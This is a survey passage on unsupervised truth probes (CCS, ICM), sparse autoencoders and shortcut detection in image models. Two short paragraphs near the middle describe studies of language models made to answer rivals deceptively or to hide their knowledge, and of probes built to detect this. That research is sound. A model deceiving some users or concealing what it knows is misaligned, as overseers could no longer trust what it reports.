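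Normalisation stops the probe from reaching a loss of 0 by giving every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, which would answer "Yes" to everything. The loss still does not distinguish true from false, because a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two readings was more accurate.

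Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with their outputs adjusted to give both answers equally often, achieved 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels achieved 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that CCS works because few features other than truth are likely to satisfy this kind of consistency.

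### Many features satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a question. Suppose a probe answers "Yes" whenever the question mentions an animal and "No" otherwise. For "Are cats reptiles?", it gives *p*(*x*⁺) = 1 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 0. For "Is grass green?", it gives *p*(*x*⁺) = 0 and *p*(*x*⁻) = 1. Both answers are wrong, but both losses are 0 because the probe is consistent and certain.

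Farquhar and colleagues also proved that, for any probe and any set of answers, another probe gives those answers with the same loss, if the loss is modified to treat "true" and "false" symmetrically. The theorems don't show that a linear probe can represent every such set of answers, or that training would find it. The learner's inductive bias has to select the answer, as with the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, which they cite as an analogy.

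Their experiments tested what that bias selects. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points. They also tried two simpler methods that did not use consistency. One split the pairs along the first principal component of the difference between their activations, and the other sorted the pairs into two clusters.

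- When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, all three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two simpler methods identified the added word accurately, as did many of the CCS probes.
- When the prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, chosen at random, all three methods predicted that opinion instead of the sentiment of the review.
- In a third test, on the topics of texts, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies out of dislike for capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer about companies, but the simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

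Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers. But as Farquhar and colleagues note, the probes in the second experiment may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the answer, rather than a representation of her belief.

### How an irrelevant word gets through

The word "Banana" appears in both texts of a pair, so it should cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why it may not. Language models seem to encode combinations of features along directions of their own. Suppose one activation depends on both the answer and the added word:

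| Added word | Activation for "positive" | Activation for "negative" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Shed | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Each column of activations averages 0, so the usual normalisation changes nothing. The two texts of each pair have opposite values, as CCS requires, and the sign of their difference identifies the added word.

Laurito and colleagues therefore group the pairs into clusters with similar average activations and normalise each cluster separately. If the "Banana" prompts form one cluster, the average for "positive" in that cluster is 1, and subtracting it leaves 0. This should not remove the information about truth, because the clusters are based on the average of each pair's two texts, which doesn't show which one is true. The table shows accuracy on film reviews with Mistral 7B, a smaller language model.

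| Method | Random words | Random words, clustered | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 77% | 56% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 81% | 68% | 69% |
| Probe trained with labels | 94% | – | 85% | – |

Stated opinions distracted the probes less than in the original experiments, and Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried. On a set of tricky factual questions, CCS reached 66% accuracy with a plain prompt and 76% with one that introduced a careful professor. Their repair, clustering, did not close this gap. It removes distracting features but cannot separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge it attributes to a character.

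### The role of variance

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS with each of its two loss terms alone. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both terms, 81% with only the confidence term and 60% with only the consistency term. On statements comparing two numbers, accuracy was 100% both with the full loss and with only the confidence term, but 66% with only the consistency term. The confidence term therefore accounts for most of CCS's accuracy, although Burns and colleagues had introduced it mainly to prevent answers of 0.5.

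A probe needs large values to be confident, and these are easiest to get along directions where the activations vary a lot. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls CCS towards the first few principal components. This explains why CCS and principal component analysis make similar predictions, and why CCS can pick up a prominent added word instead of the truth. Pixel reconstruction is also biased towards whatever varies most.

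The consistency term has the opposite weakness, because a direction along which the activations barely vary can satisfy it. Both probabilities then stay close to 0.5, so they add up to about 1 without containing any information. Schouten and Bloem propose measuring inconsistency relative to the variance along each direction. The best direction can then be computed exactly, so it doesn't depend on a random starting point. Their method's accuracy was similar to that of CCS, which on Llama 2 7B ranged from near chance to about 100% depending on the dataset. Their method can also reveal when a dataset's pairs differ in more than one prominent feature, which is when CCS tends to fail.

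Truth probes also detect different things in different layers of a language model. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes in early layers mostly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. In layer 7, a direction whose sign flips for negated sentences explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, compared with 10% for a direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence. By the middle layers, the second direction was dominant.

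### Searching for labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the language model's own predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of true-or-false labels *D* with the highest score

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label when its prompt contains all the others, *I* counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. For example, the model might have to label these four statements:

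- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

Labelling only the second and fourth statements true is consistent, and so is labelling only the first and third true. But the model assigns a higher probability to the second and fourth being true, because that fits what it learned about the word "harmless" from its training text. This helps determine which pair is true, which the CCS loss does not determine.

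Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and resolves any contradictions. It always keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels. The table compares the fine-tuned model's accuracy with that of the best CCS probe from any layer and that of the same model fine-tuned on reference labels.

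| Task | CCS | ICM | Reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The reference labels for Alpaca came from single crowdworkers, which may be why ICM could beat them.

Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which ICM should fail. The correct answer was whichever of two poems mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no basis for associating a poem's quality with the sun. ICM can therefore find only concepts that are already prominent in the model.

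*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves a similar result, that methods of this kind succeed when the pretrained model's expectations closely match the process that produced the data. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), ICM inferred the values of different groups of people about as well as human-provided labels did on four datasets. On one of those datasets, however, it did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia and made those for Brazil worse.

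### A trial on a commercial model

In an experiment at Anthropic, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies by which was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels to score replies, then used its scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained on the company's human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for maths and code. Another Anthropic model scored the two assistants, so the comparison partly depends on how that model rates replies. In an earlier version of the experiment, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons.

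Wen and colleagues suggest a process in which people still write the principles, ICM labels which replies follow them, and people then check that the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of ICM made it succeed. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its accuracy without examples and its accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. The examples probably help by clarifying the task and the answer format. A simple method that reuses the model's predictions as new examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83–100% of the gap.

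Unsupervised labels fell behind when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Correct labels gained roughly ten percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods gained less or collapsed. They did not run ICM at that size. When they ran the published ICM code on 256 examples from Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and other researchers told them of similar problems.

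They also found that the TruthfulQA test leaked information because its consistency rule grouped answers by their true labels. If "Rome" and "Moscow" were both false answers to a question, the rule required them to get the same label, so a model that was sure "Rome" was false would also label "Moscow" correctly.

All these tests used fairly convenient data. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the data harder in three ways and tested CCS, principal components and the reuse of predictions. Reusing predictions takes much less compute than ICM and gives labels of similar accuracy.

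- **Prominent distractions.** Adding a character who agreed with one of two maths solutions cost most methods over ten percentage points. Extra punctuation cost most of them less than five, and a change of tense less than two. When a prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method instead sorted them by political leaning.
- **Unbalanced data.** The researchers asked the methods to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
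- **Questions without an answer.** Methods were about as confident in judging political opinions as in judging maths solutions.

A probe trained with labels to compare the sizes of numbers, a much easier task, scored 0.87 on the commands with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. Combining several unsupervised probes helped only sometimes. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they have no labels to check the answers against.

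Even with labels, a probe can fail to identify truth if truth always coincides with something else in the training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that answer an ally truthfully and a rival deceptively. For allies, the true answer was always the one the model was instructed to give. A labelled probe trained only on ally cases ranked answers to rivals almost perfectly backwards, scoring 0.006 on the same scale. When trained on both ally and rival cases, it scored 1.000.

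*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) drops the consistency assumption and compares the model's internal response to the correct option with its response to wrong ones. The signal from this comparison persisted when a prompt or special training made models hide their knowledge. It largely disappeared after researchers made a model unlearn the subject, as expected if the signal measures knowledge.

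### Sparse autoencoders

CCS looks for one feature that the designer has in mind. A sparse autoencoder tries to find thousands that nobody has specified. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of latent values *z*, none of them negative, and its decoder rebuilds *h* by adding up fixed directions, one per latent variable, each multiplied by its value. There are usually far more latent variables than numbers in *h*. *Latent Terms* (2026) gives the standard loss:

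‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁,

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction, ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the latent values and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The penalty reflects the assumption that the language model stores each concept as a direction and that each text involves only a few concepts. Ordinary autoencoders failed because their latent variables could be rotated without changing the reconstruction, and the penalty can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose two concepts lie along perpendicular directions and a text contains only the first, with strength 1. Latent variables aligned with the concepts describe the text with a single value of 1, which gives a sum of 1. Latent variables rotated by 45° need two values of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the concepts' own directions, as long as the concepts rarely appear together.

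### Feature absorption

When one concept always implies another, the same penalty favours the wrong description. Suppose a language model stores "starts with *s*" along direction *a* and "is the word *snake*" along a perpendicular direction *b*, both of length 1. The activation for most words beginning with *s* is *a*, and for "snake" it is *a* + *b*. The table compares two pairs of latent variables, and either pair can reconstruct every activation exactly.

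| Directions of the two latent variables | Values for "sand" | Values for "snake" | Penalty for "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| *a* and (*a* + *b*)/√2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second pair has the lower loss, so training favours it. Its first latent variable activates on "sand", "salt" and "stone", so it appears to detect words beginning with *s*. But it does not activate on "snake", because the more specific latent variable has taken over that case. This is called feature absorption. A designer who used the first latent variable to find or remove the concept would miss these exceptions, and the reconstruction error would not reveal them.

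*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measured the absorption rate for all 26 first letters, defined as the share of words that a supervised probe classifies correctly but whose letter feature has been absorbed. The rate grew as autoencoders became wider and sparser. This fits the example, since a wider autoencoder has more room for latent variables for single words, and stronger pressure toward sparsity increases the benefit of absorption.

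### What each variant can find

Researchers enforce sparsity in several ways. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows what three common variants assume about how concepts are arranged.

| Variant | How it limits active latent variables | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalises the sum of their values | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
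| JumpReLU | Penalises their number and gives each a threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | Keeps only the *k* largest values | Concepts point at different angles and need equally many dimensions |

Suppose a model encodes three concepts as the values 1, 3 and 5 along one direction. A ReLU latent variable that responds to 3 must also respond to either 1 or 5, because it activates for everything on one side of a boundary. TopK can handle some curved boundaries, but it allows the same number of active latent variables for every input. That suits concepts of equal complexity, but language models seem to store truth along one dimension and the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions.

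In tests on artificial data and real activations, the variants missed the concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues designed a new variant, SpaDE, for curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions, and it recovered some of the missed concepts. They conclude that an autoencoder finds the right concepts only if its built-in assumptions match how the model stores them, and they compare this result to the impossibility theorem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how standard variants can still cover a curved concept with a group of latent variables, though no single variable represents it.

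### Different seeds, different features

The loss alone does not determine which concepts a sparse autoencoder finds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latent variables on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing just the random seed. Only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. TopK autoencoders depended on the seed more than ReLU ones did, even at the same level of sparsity.

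*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) describes 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latent variables, trained on the much smaller GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Two features counted as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45°. The models and autoencoders differ too much to compare the 75% directly with the 30% figure.

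Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mainly responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

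The unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activations, so they were not random noise. The autoencoders had divided that region differently, much as a linear autoencoder determines a subspace but not the individual latent variables. Gerasimov and colleagues also built autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often across runs. After brief training, these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary autoencoders.

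A feature's reappearance is stronger evidence for it than a convincing description. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic labelling gave plausible descriptions of features from language models with random weights.

### Comparison with supervised probes

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested autoencoders on sentences with known concepts, such as which word was the subject. TopK autoencoders and versions trained with concept labels both reconstructed the activations well, but the TopK features matched the concepts less closely.

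An ordinary probe is a strong alternative to a sparse autoencoder when a designer already knows the concept and has labelled examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that use an autoencoder's latent variables across many classification tasks, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoder. Sparse autoencoders are more clearly useful when nobody knows which concepts to look for, since they can suggest candidates for people to test with labelled data.

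## Testing trained models for shortcuts

Many designers start from a model that someone else trained. They cannot choose its objective, architecture or training pairs, so they have to test what it relies on. With a supervised classifier, they can find which pixels led it to answer "cow". An unsupervised encoder outputs only latent variables, and their use may still be undecided. But most later uses depend on which images the encoder represents as similar, and designers can trace that similarity back to the pixels that produced it.

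*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) tests several widely used image models for shortcuts. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended gestures from the people around it. A model shows the same effect when it gets right answers from irrelevant features.

### Splitting a similarity into pairs of regions

The researchers measured the similarity of two images *x* and *x*′ by the dot product of their latent variables,

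Φ₁(*x*)Φ₁(*x*′) + Φ₂(*x*)Φ₂(*x*′) + …,

where Φₖ(*x*) is the *k*th latent variable of image *x*. Their method, BiLRP, divides this number among pairs of regions:

1. For each image, take the value of one latent variable and pass it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. This procedure, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), ends with a contribution from every pixel.
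2. Multiply each pixel's contribution in the first image by each pixel's contribution in the second.
3. Repeat this for every latent variable and add up the products.

Suppose two X-rays, A and B, each have two latent variables and two regions (printed text and the lungs). The table gives invented results for step 1.

| Latent variable | From the text | From the lungs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 3 | 1 | 4 |
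| A, second | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B, first | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B, second | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The similarity between A and B is 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14. The text in A with the text in B contributes 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6, and the lungs in A with the lungs in B contribute 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. The text in A with the lungs in B adds 3, and the lungs in A with the text in B add 2. Text is therefore involved in 11 of the 14 units.

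A 224-by-224 image has about 50,000 pixels, so two such images give about 2.5 billion pairs with one pixel from each. The researchers therefore add up the contributions within patches and draw lines between the patches that matter most. The calculation needs no labels, but a person still has to judge whether the lines connect sensible things.

### Printed text in chest X-rays

They first tested PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. To imitate the start of the pandemic, when few COVID images existed, they combined 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID, with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID. They then trained a classifier to detect COVID from PubMedCLIP's latent variables.

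The classifier's accuracy, averaged over images with and without COVID, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it wrongly flagged 40% of the GitHub images without COVID as having it. When the researchers applied BiLRP to pairs of COVID images, they found that the similarity came from text-like annotations on both images. An encoder that matches images by their annotations does little to help a classifier distinguish GitHub images with COVID from those without it.

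The 40% comes from ten mistakes on only 25 test images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. The encoder is probably not the only cause of the false alarms, because the labelled data also encouraged a shortcut. All the COVID images came from GitHub, while 94% of the other training images came from the NIH, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the source.

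### Logos on trucks and people in fish photographs

Kauffmann and colleagues then examined three general-purpose models, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Barlow Twins, like SimCLR, matches augmented copies of a photograph. CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo printed in the corner of both, while the other two models used the trucks themselves. In photographs of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish.

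To measure the consequences, the researchers trained linear classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They then added the logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer distinguished garbage trucks from the others. For fish, they kept only the pictures that contained people and rebalanced the classes.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, people in all |
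|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy from the logo, as BiLRP had suggested. The fish test is harder to interpret because it removes some pictures, and the remaining ones may be more difficult. The supervised network also lost 2 points, though SimCLR and Barlow Twins lost more. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the two methods' use of cropping. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops of it, so the network can match the crops by the person alone and suppress the fish.

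### A defect detector that relies on noise

The third case was D2Neighbors, a simple anomaly detector for manufacturing defects. It scores a photograph by its squared pixel distance from the most similar photographs of flawless products, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Its average F1 score was 0.92 on five of the 15 product categories in MVTec-AD, a standard test set. The F1 score combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.

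The researchers split each anomaly score by frequency as well as by pixel, using a transform that rewrites an image as a sum of patterns from broad to fine. The transform is reversible and preserves squared distances, so it doesn't change the detector's output. Suppose two neighbouring pixels differ from the reference photograph by 3 and 1, which gives a squared distance of 10. Their shared shift accounts for (3 + 1)²/2 = 8 of this, and the contrast between them for the remaining (3 − 1)²/2 = 2. In the real detector, most of the score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from very fine patterns in the background.

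Kauffmann and colleagues then changed how the photographs were shrunk before testing. The original method kept single pixels and discarded the rest, which left a lot of fine noise. The new method smoothed neighbouring pixels together and produced better pictures, but the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

Better pictures can hide defects. In an invented example, fine noise adds 10 to every score, a defect adds 3, and the alarm threshold is 11.5. A defective product scores 13 and sets off the alarm. If smoothing reduces the noise to 4, the same product scores 7 and passes. Lowering the threshold to 5.5 would solve the problem, so a factory that readjusted its threshold after smoothing might also avoid some of the damage in practice.

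The choice of distance also affects how much the background adds to the score. Suppose 10,000 background pixels are each off by 0.01, and 25 defect pixels are each off by 1. The table shows what each group of pixels adds, along with the real detector's F1 scores before and after the change in resizing.

| Differences added up | Background | Defect | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 100 | 25 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
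| Squared | 1 | 25 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| To the fourth power | 0.0001 | 25 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

### Repairs inside the model

The researchers repaired the models themselves without changing the classifiers or thresholds built on them. In CLIP, they removed the early-layer feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on trucks was then 85.2% on the original pictures and 85.0% with the logo on all of them. They gave the anomaly detectors a new first layer that blurs the image. D2Neighbors then scored 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one, and PatchCore scored 0.97 and 0.96.

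A repair of this kind benefits every later use of the model, but it also removes information that some of those uses may need. A CLIP model with a weaker response to text may be worse at recognising shop signs, and blurring could hide a hairline scratch. Kauffmann and colleagues reported no repaired version for the X-ray or fish cases. The fish problem looks harder to fix by removing information, because the similarities already lacked the features for fish.

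### Is the learner or the data at fault?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects arise less from the data than from the inductive biases of the models and their training methods. The case is strongest for anomaly detection, because D2Neighbors adds up pixel differences by design, whatever photographs it receives.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* had already explained mathematically why a related detector, kernel density estimation, can base its scores on something other than defects. When images have many pixels, the distances between them become nearly equal, and the anomaly score comes close to the squared distance from the average image. The grain of any piece of wood differs from the average of many pieces, and this difference affects the score far more than a few small holes do. The detector still separated flawed from flawless wood very well (94.7 on a scale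 where 50 is guessing), but the pixels that drove its scores matched the true defects poorly (about 32 out of 100). More photographs would not help, because they would barely change the average image.

The argument is weaker for CLIP and PubMedCLIP. They learn from human-written captions, so they are unsupervised only in that nobody labelled the images for a particular task. Text in a picture often helps to identify its caption. The text shortcut is therefore a correlation in the training data, much like those that supervised classifiers learn from labels. Earlier work had found supervised classifiers relying on the same garbage-truck logos. CLIP also differs from SimCLR in both its training data and its objective, so comparing the two models cannot show which difference matters.

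### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Models for pathology offer a test without captions, since most of them learn from images of tissue alone. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so an image can reveal where it came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten such models on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar latent variables and computed a robustness index:

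neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

If an average image has 30 neighbours with the same cancer type and 40 from the same centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with an index of 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A model that arranged the images at random would score about 1, because about 21% of all pairs of images in this dataset share a cancer type and about 21% share a centre.

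A linear probe on Phikon-v2 identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. The signature also led to wrong diagnoses. De Jong and colleagues took the two cancer types with images from all five centres, classified each image by its nearest neighbours, and looked at the neighbours behind each mistake. If the centre had no influence, about a fifth of these misleading neighbours would come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre.

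Centres may also treat different kinds of patients, so differences between their images could be biological. Scanning the same tissue on several machines rules this out. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) tested models on such scans in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* and still found scanner bias.

Larger training sets seem to make models more robust, though not enough. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a study by Kömen and colleagues of 20 pathology models, in which robustness correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). No model was fully robust, and performance still dropped between centres after the researchers both standardised the stain colours and corrected the latent variables. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) ranked 20 models with a new robustness measure. The rankings were similar across three datasets,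 which suggests that robustness depends largely on the model rather than the particular test.

The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues predicts these signatures when the augmentations leave traces of the stain and scanner unchanged. The traces come from the data, and the choice of pairs rewards the model for keeping them.

### Training against the stain and scanner

If the pairs are the problem, better pairs should help. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which fine-tunes a trained model on a public dataset of 46 tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Each matched pair shows the same spot in the tissue under different combinations of stain and scanner. The negatives show other spots under the same combination as the correct match, so the model cannot use stain or scanner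 to identify the match. Gulati and Nemenman applied the same principle by taking negatives from the same video.

The researchers trained additions to seven models, amounting to less than 5% of each model's weights. They used a different robustness index: of the neighbours that share either the biological class (such as the cancer type) or the centre, but not both, the proportion that share the class. All seven models improved, Phikon-v2 from 0.470 to 0.836 and Virchow2, already the best, from 0.861 to 0.909. Every model also improved on average at predicting gene activity from images and at classifying whole slides.

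The gains in the index may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same benchmark to decide when to stop training. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier on that benchmark changed by only −0.005 to +0.003. Several models' confidence estimates also became less accurate. The training pairs differ only in stain and scanner, so they do not train a model to ignore other differences between hospitals.

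### Camera and compression traces

Ordinary photographs contain barely visible traces of processing, such as JPEG compression and sharpening, and of the camera and its settings. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 image encoders for these traces. Models trained on images and captions, such as CLIP, encoded the most. Linear probes on their latent variables could identify which of six JPEG settings an image had with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by guessing.

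A probe trained to identify the camera could rely on the subject of the photo, since people photograph birds and kitchens with different equipment. The researchers therefore covered the central 95% of each picture, which left too little visible to recognise objects. Probes on every caption-trained model still identified which of nine manufacturers made the camera with over 20% accuracy, and some exceeded 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

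The traces also interfered with recognising content. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. Given one photograph, each model had to find its partner among other pictures. Every model did worse when the other pictures came from the same type of camera as the given photograph than when they came from the other type. One model fell from almost perfect to below 85%.

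Self-supervised models, which train with strong augmentations, were generally the least affected by processing traces. To test whether augmentations were the reason, the researchers trained a CLIP-style model with and without random colour changes, greyscale and blur. Adding these augmentations greatly reduced the processing traces in the model, but reduced camera traces less consistently. Augmentations cannot be the whole explanation, because SigLIP, a caption-trained model without strong augmentations, encoded relatively little about JPEG compression.

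### Changing only the data

Unlike the comparison of CLIP with SimCLR, a follow-up study, *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026), kept the network and training method fixed and varied only the data. The researchers assigned one of 22 JPEG settings to each ImageNet class and compressed a chosen share of the class's images with that setting. They gave the other images random settings.

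A probe could barely detect the JPEG setting when compression was not linked to class, but its accuracy rose as the link grew stronger. Probes also became better at detecting resizing, the camera's manufacturer and the aperture, which the researchers had not linked to the classes, so the network had apparently become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general. When the link was strong, classification accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training data.

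Such links occur naturally. In LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million images from LAION, with weak, ordinary and strong links between caption topics and camera settings, and trained a CLIP-style model on each. The camera interfered more with recognising content when the link was stronger, although the probe results were less clear.

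For models trained on labels or captions, correlations in the data are a major cause, which limits how far the conclusion of Kauffmann and colleagues extends to CLIP. The learner still matters, since augmentations weaken the traces without changing the dataset. Self-supervised models have no labels or captions for a trace to correlate with, but Stojnić and colleagues note that a trace can still help these models match two copies of one image.

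They also tested two ways to reduce these traces. The first was to train a supervised network with colour changes, greyscale and blur, which reduced both kinds of trace and raised the network's accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%. The second was to add a linear layer to an already trained model and train the layer to stop a classifier from detecting the JPEG setting. This also weakened other kinds of trace, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly. On altered or unusual images, the added layer often helped the most sensitive models but sometimes hurt DINOv2, whose traces were already weak.

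These traces are a nuisance only for some purposes. The networks with the strongest links between class and compression were also noticeably better at telling AI-generated images from real ones.

### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Ramos and colleagues knew to look for JPEG settings. Two methods from 2026 try to find shortcuts that nobody has named in advance.

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) describes a method it calls label-free. The method needs no labels for the bias, but it does need a classifier, correct class labels and enough mistakes to study. It first breaks the classifier's activations into a few concepts, which a person can view as sets of image patches. For each mistake, it then computes a small change to the activations that would push the classifier towards the right answer. If correcting missed waterbirds tends to add the concept "sea",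 and correcting landbirds mistaken for waterbirds tends to remove it, the classifier has probably been using the sea as evidence of a waterbird.

On Waterbirds, suppressing the high-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number at random lowered it slightly. On CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut was gender. Suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the concepts matched gender only weakly. A person had to inspect the patches to find that they mostly showed the shape and length of hair.

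*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works with any model that can rank images by how well they fit a word, without class labels or a task. The method captions every image in a collection, extracts the things mentioned, and compares how often each appears in the top-ranked images and in the whole collection. One model favoured smiling faces when ranking a set of face photographs by the word "good".

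Inaccurate captions can still show the direction of a difference between groups. Suppose the captioning model mentions a smile for 60% of smiling faces and 10% of faces that are not smiling. If 30% of all the faces and 50% of the top-ranked ones are smiling, the captions mention smiles for 25% and 35% of them. The measured gap is 10 points instead of 20, but it has the right sign. This reasoning requires the captioning model's error rates to be the same in both groups. For the query "person", 14 of 15 associations found in one set of faces had the same direction in another, so most were not specific to a single dataset.

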